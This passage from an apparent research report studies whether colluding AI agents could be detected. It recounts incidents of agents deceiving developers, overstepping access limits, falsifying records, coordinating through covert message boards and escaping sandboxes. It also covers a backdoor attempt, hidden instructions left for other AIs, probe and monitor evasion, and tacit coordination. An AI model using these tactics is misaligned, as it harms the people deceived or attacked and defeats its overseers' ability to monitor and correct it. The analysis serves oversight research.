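Copies are not perfectly alike, because each has its own history and a model's output is somewhat random. For example, a few of the July agents considered reporting, but the great majority did not. The 122 transcripts from a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, provide a small check. None of those agents informed either. Taken alone, and assuming independence, that result would put p for Sol below about 2.4%.

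The physicist David Robert Grimes published a similar model of human conspiracies in 2016. Each conspirator has a small chance of exposing the secret in any year, so a conspiracy becomes less likely to survive as it grows or gets older. Grimes estimated that chance from conspiracies that had come to light, including the surveillance programme that Snowden revealed. Like the data on spies, the estimate leaves out the cases that nobody exposed. The model also assumes that people act independently, although colleagues share loyalties and fears.

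Human conspirators have years to fall out, confide in a friend or start to feel guilty, but many AI instances stop within days. The whole attack on Hugging Face took less than three days. A plot among short-lived copies might be over before a yearly rate of exposure had much effect.

Different models would be more useful as informers than more copies of the same model. If five models each had an independent 20% chance of informing, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did. This is a good argument for the variety that Drexler recommends, but companies train their models with similar methods on similar data, so the models' choices may not be independent. All eight models in the peer-preservation study protected another AI, even though they came from six developers.

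## Does it need people, and would they help?

People have more varied loyalties and interests than AI models do, so a group of human helpers is more likely to include an informer. A misaligned AI would therefore probably prefer to work without people if it could, but for now several ordinary steps require a person.

### Where a plan runs into people

Physical work is the most obvious of these steps. An AI on a server cannot install a hard drive, collect a parcel or repair a generator, and few places have robots that could.

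Rules create other obstacles. Many organisations require a person to approve software changes, large payments or requests for data. Leasing a building or registering a company generally takes a legal identity, which an AI doesn't have. An AI can send cryptocurrency without a bank, but it must first get the money from an employer, a customer or a victim. Closed systems, such as a company's internal network, usually admit only the people and programs that staff have authorised.

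An AI can break into a system instead of getting a person's consent to use it. Hugging Face rejected some of OpenAI's agents as bots in July, and OpenAI told METR that it had not seen any of them open an account. The agents got in with credentials that real users had left exposed. If companies fix weaknesses like this, an AI will have more reason to try to fool their staff instead.

People may also have helped those agents without knowing it. Some datasets on Hugging Face are available only with permission, and the agents asked for access to several. A few requests succeeded, and any owner who approved one by hand became a partner in the attack. One agent chose a stolen account to apply from because the account looked well established and seemed more likely to win approval.

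### Deceived, hired or willing

How much a helper knows affects both the evidence the contact leaves and the chance that someone reports it.

| Helper | What the person knows | Evidence of the contact | Who might report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Believes the request is legitimate | The request, the messages around it and a record of the approval | The person, once suspicious, or anyone else who sees the request |
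| Paid without knowing the purpose | Knows the task but not the aim | An advertisement, a payment and proof of the work | The worker, the marketplace or the payment company |
| Willing | Knows the aim and agrees with it, or is content to be paid for it | Private conversations, money and unusual behaviour at work | A friend, a colleague or the accomplice after a change of heart |

People the AI has tricked into helping have little to hide, so they will normally give investigators their emails. But they won't report anything until they notice something odd, and by then they may have done everything the AI needed.

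Willing accomplices know about the AI's plan, but reporting it would expose their own part in it. They may delete messages and lie, as spies do. If they do talk, they can explain what the AI is trying to achieve.

Hired workers may see nothing worth reporting, because the task itself can be innocent. Someone paid to photograph a building has no way of knowing why the customer wants the picture.

An AI could also coerce someone who understands the plan and objects to it. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the fictional executive Kyle had a strong reason to report Claude, but the blackmail gave him an equally strong reason to keep quiet.

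As far as investigators have found, nobody knowingly helped the agents that attacked Hugging Face or the agents in a British test later that month. There is little evidence yet on how many people would agree to help a misaligned AI if it asked them openly.

### Jobs posted by AI agents

AI agents have been able to hire people through a website called RentAHuman since February 2026. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) compares it to a bare-bones version of other freelance marketplaces. People list their skills and location, and agents search the profiles and assign tasks. The Decoder reports that workers are paid in stablecoins, cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value. One early job offered $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign that read "An AI paid me to hold this sign". The Decoder described the site as probably a joke.

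The site soon had more than 11,000 job advertisements, according to Semafor, including one that paid $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. RentAHuman mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat in its profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor. The number of advertisements probably exaggerates how much hiring happens, since the Ars Technica reporter looked for work there for two days and earned nothing.

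*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 of the advertisements and found that 99, about a third, had come through connections meant for software. People can also write programs that post advertisements, so the share that an AI posted on its own initiative may be smaller. The paper also identified six kinds of abuse, including credential fraud and impersonation. Those services would suit an AI without a legal identity, although a human fraudster could want them just as much.

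Hiring someone leaves a lot of evidence. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* explains that workers submit a verified photograph or location data to get paid. An investigator could trace a job from the worker to the account that paid for it, though an AI might have stolen that account. Workers may be slow to report a suspicious job, because anyone who takes odd jobs from an AI expects some of the requests to be strange.

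### A maintainer, a student and an invented supporter

The British test produced a much more serious attempt to win people over. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to get through a simulated computer network to reach protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

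Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words connected with the exercise, and found an unrelated project. A coincidence involving another developer's email address seemed to confirm that the project was connected to the exercise. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent then planned to get malicious code into the project, wait for a computer in the exercise to install the update, and take control of that computer. No such computer existed, but the project's real users could have installed the code.

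The agent submitted the malicious code together with a genuine bug fix. The code first needed approval from the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malware and publicly warned the maintainer.

The agent denied it and altered the code. It later claimed to have left the harmful part in by accident after private testing. It then used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found no malware. Willison (2026) quotes a summary of the agent's reasoning, which shows that it planned a comment that "reads as independent feedback". The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification.

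Demir did not realise that he was arguing with an AI, and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the replies made him doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment, and used Claude to help evaluate the code. This convinced him that he had been right. Claude, which belongs to the same family of models as the agent, helped to expose it once a person asked.

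The agent also emailed two developers under invented names. Some of the emails carried malicious downloads meant to get it the credentials to approve its own code. It left hidden instructions for the AI assistants it expected programmers to use, and a false message telling the next AI agent that the maintainer had already approved the change. The maintainer refused the code and confirmed that it was malicious. The effort lasted about 34 hours, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

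The agent needed only one person's approval, but it had to ask in public, where anyone could object. Suppose 20 people look at a proposal and each has a 5% chance of spotting the malware and speaking up. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Fake supporters lower that chance by making people who notice a problem doubt themselves. In a project that hardly anyone reads, the maintainer may be the only safeguard.

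Demir's warning stopped the code without exposing the AI. He thought he was dealing with people, and he told a maintainer who had no power to switch the agent off. The agent considered coming back under a new identity. An AI can easily abandon an invented person, whereas a spy may go to prison if an informer names him. A warning can stop the AI itself only if it reaches whoever runs it.

### Open internet, missing filters and a wrong prompt

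AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet, so they did not have to break out of the test, and none of them attacked AISI's own systems. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full abilities. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because AISI did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction.

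Some tasks were misconfigured. Agents attempting the harder of two exercises sometimes received the instructions for the easier one, which led them to believe they could not succeed within the rules. OpenAI's agents had also cheated when they faced impossible tasks. But AISI notes that in some runs agents broke the rules even though they had the instructions they needed.

Several commentators put much of the blame on the test. Schneier (2026) read the prompt that AISI published and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes rather than broken rules. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was more worried. He pointed out that models from several companies behave this way, even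 though their developers have financial incentives worth billions of dollars to prevent it.

Mitchell and Schneier have a good case about motive, since the agent was trying to finish its exercise and nothing suggests that it had a hidden aim of its own. Its methods are less reassuring, because an AI with a worse aim could use them on the same maintainer.

The agent also may not have understood that it was deceiving real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged GitHub to be "genuinely real", but it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. It might have stopped if it had known they were not. Even so, in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, AISI told CNN's Liu and Gold that it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person.

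The incident doesn't show how much more likely Mythos 5 is to do this than other models. The Hacker News warns that 17 actions against two is a count, not a rate. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). But the two models may not have worked under the same conditions, and the runs were not independent because some agents reused what earlier ones had left.

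### How the institute noticed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to hide its activity and get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff began examining what it had done within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within about an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

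This was about three days after the first unsanctioned actions. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing designed to watch the agents' conduct during the exercise. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw the same fault in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American.

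An earlier warning may have been available. Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, this model once refused to continue, writing that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering or account compromise, and then resumed its summary. A program that read the summaries as they appeared could have alerted someone to the refusal.

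AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, containing more than 212,000 messages, and began scanning about 40,000 earlier ones for similar conduct. It is adding real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. It also plans an outside review by METR, and Anthropic intends to assess the transcripts separately. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the agents failed only narrowly, because of a person's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

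### Accounts for the next agent

One agent in the exercise also looked for help from other AIs. It left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with any agent working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and other materials. Later agents found and used these, although AISI had run each agent in a separate session. The Record describes rules that an agent wrote for the others, explaining how to avoid using up a shared allowance and asking them to post any solutions they found.

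A working account was the closest thing these agents had to a legal identity. The main agent had some trouble with GitHub's sign-up checks, which an agent that inherited an account could skip. GitHub also suspended at least one account after an agent used it to create malicious repositories, and the agent appealed.

Sharing accounts also links runs that would otherwise look unrelated, so an investigator who identified one account could look for every agent that had used it. Anyone on GitHub could also see the offers of collaboration, and AISI worked with the company to remove what the agents had left.

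### The email that an agent vetoed

The Hugging Face agents were more hesitant about contacting people. One of them found login details for an email account on a computer the group had broken into. It considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to explain its research and ask for access. But it worried that contacting a real researcher might count as social engineering, so it asked the other agents to approve or veto the idea.

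An agent called 38148C vetoed the email, reasoning that the message would probably be unwanted. It advised the first agent to get data only through Hugging Face itself, and the first agent obeyed.

38148C objected to deceiving a person, but it was not cautious in general. It found the leaked credentials and was the first agent to extract private data from a Hugging Face server. Other agents in the group were less strict about deception, and at least one had picked a stolen account in the hope of impressing a dataset owner.

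The veto is only one decision, and METR found that ethical objections rarely restrained the group. The email's author could at least ask other agents, whereas the Mythos 5 agent continued its campaign without a second opinion. But the group could also weaken an agent's scruples. One agent knew that the attack was out of scope and carried on, partly because its peers were doing it.

An AI that refuses to deceive people will find it harder to obtain approvals, identities and physical help. It will also avoid the kind of contact that let Demir raise the alarm. The attack on Hugging Face did far more damage than the one on the maintainer, and the agents carried it out largely without speaking to anyone.

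### When a person directs the AI

An AI may also help a person seize power. In the AI Futures Project's variation on *AI 2027*, the head of OpenBrain secretly makes the company's AIs loyal to himself. Members of the project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become a dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AIs do not seize power for themselves. They think the chance is higher if they include small groups of plotters.

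The scenario assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want but cannot reliably check which goals it has, and that one company is well ahead of the rest. The executive fears that the government will take control of OpenBrain. He has private access to a copy of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of their conversations, and he asks it whether a secret loyalty is feasible.

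Agent-3 can do the technical work with a team of copies, but it needs access to databases and computers, and someone has to switch off some of the monitors. The executive already has many of the necessary permissions. He gets the rest by asking a few submissive employees on the security and alignment teams, who believe they are helping with a confidential investigation into spies. The copies then train the next model, Agent-4, to serve him, and Agent-4 passes that loyalty to Agent-5.

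By the time the government sets up an oversight committee, the AIs advising it are already working for the executive. Rival companies demand an audit, but Agent-5 defeats their tests. Agent-5 also promotes the executive on social media and sabotages his opponents, and he eventually controls the government through the president.

An AI in this position has a handler, so investigators can look for one. They could ask who requested the extra permissions, why the monitoring stopped and which employees approved it. Those employees did not know about the plot, so they would have little reason to protect it. Investigators could also examine the executive's finances, messages and meetings, as they would with a suspected spy. Even if the AI keeps no record of its conversations with him, he still has to deal with people who remember what he asked for.

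The suspect is hard to investigate because he runs the company and can tell the security team what to look into. In the scenario, he uses a supposed hunt for spies as his cover. The investigators would have to answer to somebody else, such as a government agency, and act early, because once the executive controls the AIs that officials rely on, a witness may have nobody safe to tell.

The AI Futures Project is unsure whether one plotter would do better than a small group. Bringing the heads of security and alignment into the plot would give it more access and leave fewer potential whistleblowers outside it. But a powerful AI could make most human allies unnecessary. The project notes that many of today's prominent dictatorships look more like one person's takeover than a group's, even if the dictator used people who knew little of the plan.

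It recommends early transparency about what happens inside AI companies, and tamper-proof oversight of all their employees. A company could also give each person only the access their job requires and make sensitive permissions depend on several people, so that the plotter would have to deceive or recruit more of them. According to the project, a suitably concerned government could prevent this kind of coup much more easily than misalignment.

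The executive could also be wrong about who is in charge. If he cannot check Agent-4's goals, he cannot know whether it is loyal or only using him for as long as it needs him. The AI Futures Project says the two cases would look basically identical from the outside. In either case he would request the same permissions and mislead the same employees, so an investigation that began with his conduct could uncover either plot.

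## Can the messages between partners be caught?

An AI that works with partners usually has to communicate with them, and a developer can find those messages more easily than the FBI could find Hanssen's. Getting someone to read them in time and act on them is harder. OpenAI's servers held its agents' messages from May, and staff noticed them at least twice before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

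### What a developer has that the FBI lacked

The FBI identified Hanssen through a file that his handlers had kept in Moscow and a defector handed over. A developer can keep such a record itself, because its models normally run on computers it owns or rents. It can save every word they write, including their chains of thought, and search the record again once it learns what to look for. OpenAI did this after the attack, reviewing the reasoning, actions and answers from millions of past runs. A developer can also put a model back into the same situation to see what it does, and can stop every instance at once.

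The difficulty is the amount of text. According to METR, the part of OpenAI's package store that served as the main message board held about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even if each were only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would need about 30 years to finish them. The investigators left much of the reading to AI analysts, which used about $400,000 worth of computing.

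An AI may also be able to alter the evidence against it. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the store, and METR's copy of the board dates from the following day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the messages, but could not rule it out. On the same day, agents obtained login details for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Hanssen could follow the FBI's investigation on its computers, but he could not edit the file in Moscow.

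### Content, traffic and conduct

A message can expose partners through its content, the traffic it causes, or what the sender and receiver do and think before and after it.

The content of the messages is the most informative, because it can reveal the aim, the members of the group and their next step, but it is also easy to misread. METR's investigators found the board's messages hard to interpret without a lot of context, and the agents had given ordinary words such as "poisoned" their own meanings. Partners must be able to recognise each other's messages, and this can also help an investigator. The agents marked theirs with a common prefix, and once OpenAI knew this, a simple text search found 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board.

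An investigator can study traffic, meaning who connects to what, when and how often, without understanding the messages. METR's first look at the other 18.8 million entries suggested that fewer than 5% came from ordinary use of the store, so even a rough check of what agents were requesting might have shown that something was wrong. But heavy traffic can also come from a faulty program, and counting messages doesn't reveal changes in their purpose. OpenAI later reviewed one training run that helped produce the research model behind most of the attack. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

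An agent's actions and written reasoning can both be evidence of contact with a partner. If an agent opens a shared folder, then drops its assigned task and starts attacking another company, the folder is worth investigating even if nobody can read what is in it. An agent may also state the connection in its reasoning. One of OpenAI's agents wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Actions can mislead, though, because two copies with the same task may do the same thing without any contact.

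These kinds of evidence are strongest together. METR picked 100 board messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this it estimated that the agents whose transcripts it had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. An investigator could therefore usually trace a message to its author and see what the author had been thinking, which the FBI could rarely do with a letter to the KGB.

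### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to discover the agents' communication before they broke into Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff or their tools noticed | Main evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Conduct | Agents went on using the store to communicate |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | Traffic | Staff traced the activity to the test and the board, but let the test continue |
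| 4–5 July | The store failing under the agents' activity | Traffic | Staff took the store offline and rebuilt it |
| 19 July | Unusual requests linked to the store's accounts | Traffic | Staff stopped the test and found the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

The earliest known file an agent left in the store dates from 20 April, and the first message from 12 May. The agents could post without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login for installing software. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store, partly by sharing what they had learned. An internal team saw some of this at about that time, more than six weeks before the attack.

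A tool that watches for suspicious network activity raised the alert on 27 June. The responders found that agents in the hacking test were using the store both as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The staff on call knew this but advised that there was no need to stop the test, apparently because they did not think the channel was dangerous enough.

The outage late on 4 July led to a more serious response. While restoring the store, staff found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over the next day they removed the shared login and blocked the routes the agents had used. They also reported the security flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

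These repairs addressed the break-in more than the communication between agents. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why such contact mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board running by the afternoon of 8 July, less than three days after the rebuilt store came online.

OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier boards were in use, and its later review found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. Erasing the messages could not remove what the model had learned. If the FBI discovers a spy's dead drop, it can watch or close it, and the spy must arrange another with the handler. But OpenAI's agents could find a new meeting place without arranging one beforehand, because they were copies of the same model with access to the same store.

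### How the companies learned of the attack

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without seeing the agents' board. It uses a language model to sort through its security data, and several matching signals led staff to the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack within hours, a job that would usually take days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models for its investigation, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on their own computers. When the company announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system of agents had carried it out, but not which model the agents ran on.

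OpenAI had the opposite problem. Its servers held the agents' plans, stolen credentials and reports of success, but it did not know that its agents had attacked anyone. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data.

The connection emerged indirectly. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged agents interfering with the company's own systems, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test. Responders then found an account on another company's service where agents had been storing files, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the outside account and the name of OpenAI's package store.

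This happened more than nine days after agents first extracted private data from a Hugging Face server and a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. Hugging Face had evidence of the agents' conduct, and OpenAI had their messages, but identifying the attacker required both. Evidence may be split in a similar way whenever an AI acts outside its developer's systems, so how soon the AI is caught may depend partly on how quickly a victim publishes what it knows.

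### Would anyone have read the warning?

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have caught the early activity in July and alerted the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time, OpenAI monitored some chains of thought, mainly those of its staff's coding agents, and paid less attention to research work such as the hacking test.

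The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about the board, the attack and their plans to fool the scorer. Many tried to falsify the record of their actions, but METR found that they showed little interest in changing the record of their reasoning. METR suggests they may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading it, since OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning. A monitor could also have missed the first day and still given a day's notice, because agents started the main board more than two days before they extracted data from Hugging Face.

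However, this is OpenAI's own estimate, and METR's investigation did not cover it. OpenAI has also improved its searches for this kind of behaviour since learning what happened. A monitor built with that knowledge would do well on the same incident but might do worse on agents that behaved differently. The estimate also does not include how many false alarms staff would have had to deal with.

An alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the test, and the staff who found the board on 27 June had let it continue. In response, OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and its most serious alerts go to someone on duty at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI is also drafting rules that would require a response to unauthorised coordination between agents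 even if there is no visible damage yet.

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin stopping the test until 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and took control of one of the underlying machines. The theft of the secrets began at about 14:43, so if staff had paused the test within an hour of the alert, they would have stopped it before the theft began.

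AISI had also recorded its agents' messages in July without anyone reading them as they arrived, and a traffic alert eventually revealed the problem. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its testing around the start of October.

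### Looking for collusion inside the model

Monitors that read text depend on agents writing something revealing. A developer can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing and producing text. Researchers train a small program called a probe to recognise patterns in these numbers that accompany deception or collusion. In earlier studies, probes identified colluding groups almost perfectly.

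Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that these scores were far too favourable. They simulated 2,500 committee meetings of three to eight AI agents, mostly instances of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. The agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted for one of two options. In some meetings, one or more agents had a secret instruction to push the option that the evidence did not support. When there were several such agents, they also had a private channel. The monitor could see neither the instruction nor the channel.

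The researchers scored each detector partly by how often it rated a randomly chosen colluder as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent agent. On this measure, a detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

One flaw in the earlier work was that it scored meetings after the vote. At that point, a rule that simply flagged any meeting with a vote for the colluders' option scored 0.990. Before the vote, when a warning would be more useful, the same rule found nothing.

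Earlier studies had also compared colluders only with agents that had never received a secret instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused to follow it. One published type of probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers, scoring 0.46. Their reconstruction of another detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. Both were mostly detecting that an agent had received the instruction.

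The comparison with monitors that read text was also misleading. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote, so the public discussion contained little evidence of collusion. At a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of innocent meetings, the best monitor reading the agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts, and the best probe caught 86%. Much of that gap arose because the two had access to different information, and a developer that knew about the private channel could read it directly.

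The researchers then trained a second probe on agents that had all received the same instruction and could accept or refuse it, so this probe had to detect signs of the decision itself.

| Test | Best probe trained on instructed agents | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Telling colluders from agents that refused | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same test with the instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
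| Attempts caught before the vote, with 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% at best |
| Groups caught when the goal was in the weights, at the same threshold | 100%, with false alarms in 21–28% of innocent groups | 14%, with no false alarms |

The last row is the most relevant to a misaligned AI, which would have acquired its aims in training and might never be told to collude. The researchers trained the collusive goal into some of the agents' weights and gave every agent the same honest instructions. Both probes could still rank these agents as more suspicious than the others, but neither was usable as an alarm without adjustment, because one raised too many false alarms and the other missed most of the colluding groups. The test also covered only ten scenarios, and the probes may have been reacting to some trace of the training other than collusion.

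When the researchers told the agents that a monitor was examining their messages and internal activity, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to avoid detection, although resetting the alarm threshold recovered much of the loss.

Even a 1% false alarm rate would produce many false alarms for a large developer. Suppose it runs 100,000 groups of agents a day and ten of them are colluding. A probe that catches 45% of attempts would flag four or five of the ten, along with about 1,000 innocent groups. Staff would need another way to decide which alerts to investigate.

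Reading the messages can work better than using a probe if agents are open about what they are doing. Mohsin and Rahman tried their probe on conversations from another study, in which agents had colluded openly without being told to. The probe scored 0.50, no better than guessing, while a simple program that looked at which words the agents used scored 0.89. The agents in July were just as open, so an ordinary text monitor would probably have done well on them.

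A larger group makes an informer more likely, and it also gives a monitor more chances to catch a message. Agents posted 1,188 messages on the main board in its first three hours. A monitor that recognised one message in 1,000 would have had about a 70% chance of catching at least one. The true chance may be lower, because messages on one board tend to resemble each other.

Agents that expect to be watched may be much more careful. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents managed to recognise each other as partners while being observed, most monitoring set-ups missed more than half of the cases at a 5% false-alarm rate.

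### Models that leave less to read

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers now commonly use one AI to monitor another (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes AISI's tests of new models before release and reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

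One reason is that models can do more thinking without writing it down. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how often models do it in ordinary use.

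In another test, AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

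These results are more discouraging for catching a lone AI than for catching a group. An instance that can plan silently may leave no written reasoning to examine, but to share a detailed plan with another instance, it has to put the plan somewhere the other can read. A developer that controls every shared system could find the plan there, but it would have to know about all of them, and OpenAI had not expected agents to talk to each other through a package store.

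AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. This is somewhat reassuring about large plans, because a group that has to recruit partners, divide up work and move files will usually have to do more than one that only needs to escape a weak sandbox.

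## Could copies act together without exchanging messages?

Copies of one model might be able to work together without exchanging messages through tacit coordination, in which each predicts what the others will do. A copy is well placed to make that prediction because it can work out what it would do in their place. Monitors could not catch this coordination by intercepting messages, since there would be none.

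### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people coordinate when they cannot talk. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if their numbers match. Players who chose at random would win 1% of the time. People do better because they often choose 1, 50 or 100.

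Two players who must pick the same number without communicating might choose 50 over 37 because 50 stands out and each expects the other to notice that, even though the rules favor neither number. Schelling called this kind of choice a focal point. It works only if the players have a similar sense of what stands out. People get that sense from a common culture, and copies of a model get it from having the same weights. The copies may also give the same answer without thinking about each other.

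### How often would copies agree?

Suppose each copy independently picks option i with probability p_i. The chance that n copies all pick the same option is:

Σ p_i^n

If each copy chooses independently among ten options, picking one favourite 60% of the time and the other nine equally often, two copies agree 0.6² + 9 × 0.044² = 38% of the time. The chance that all copies agree falls quickly as the group grows, unless they favour the same option very strongly.

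| How often each copy picks the favourite | 2 copies agree | 10 copies agree | 100 copies agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 38% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Many plans can work without every copy agreeing. If 100 copies each independently have a 60% chance of choosing the most popular option, there is a 98% chance that at least half of them will choose it.

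Copies can favour one option this strongly even when the options are practically unlimited and they have nothing to gain by matching. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model started building a game at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work on the code, and 18 named theirs "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 would have matched at least 35% of the time. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

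Copies in ordinary use have different tasks and histories, so Anthropic expects them to vary more than copies did in its experiments. This could make them much less likely to agree. Suppose one copy's task leads it to pick option A 95% of the time, and another's leads it to pick option B 95% of the time. The chance that they agree is then about 1%, compared with 90% if they had the same favourite.

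### Similar answers or mutual prediction?

Aharon and colleagues tested language models on multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some instructions were to choose freely, and others were to match a partner's choice. In the scores below, 1 is roughly what random choice would produce, and higher numbers mean more agreement.

| Questions and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
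|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, free choice | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, free choice | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models agreed fairly often without trying to, and trying added little, whereas people rarely agreed unless they tried. When choosing freely, the models already had more than 80% of the advantage over random choice that they had when trying to agree, compared with less than 20% for people. The scores combine closely related models from each family, so exact copies might agree more often.

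Thinking for longer didn't help the models either. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. That works only if its partner gets the list in the same order, but the researchers had shuffled it.

Models can also miss a focal point that is obvious to people. When asked to choose the same prize as a partner, people overwhelmingly chose money, while models most often chose chocolate. Two people picked at random would have matched 87% of the time on this question, and two models 54%. When choosing from a list of years, many models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number. Such choices would make it harder for a model to coordinate with a person, but two copies could still coordinate if both made the same unusual choice.

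Models from different companies agree less reliably. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal test, gave five models from 2025 the same 75 prompts and scored each model by how many others gave the same answer. All five chose 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10 and "pond" when asked for a minor lake, but Grok 4 answered "Grok" when asked to name an AI model. On average, two models matched on only 43% of the prompts.

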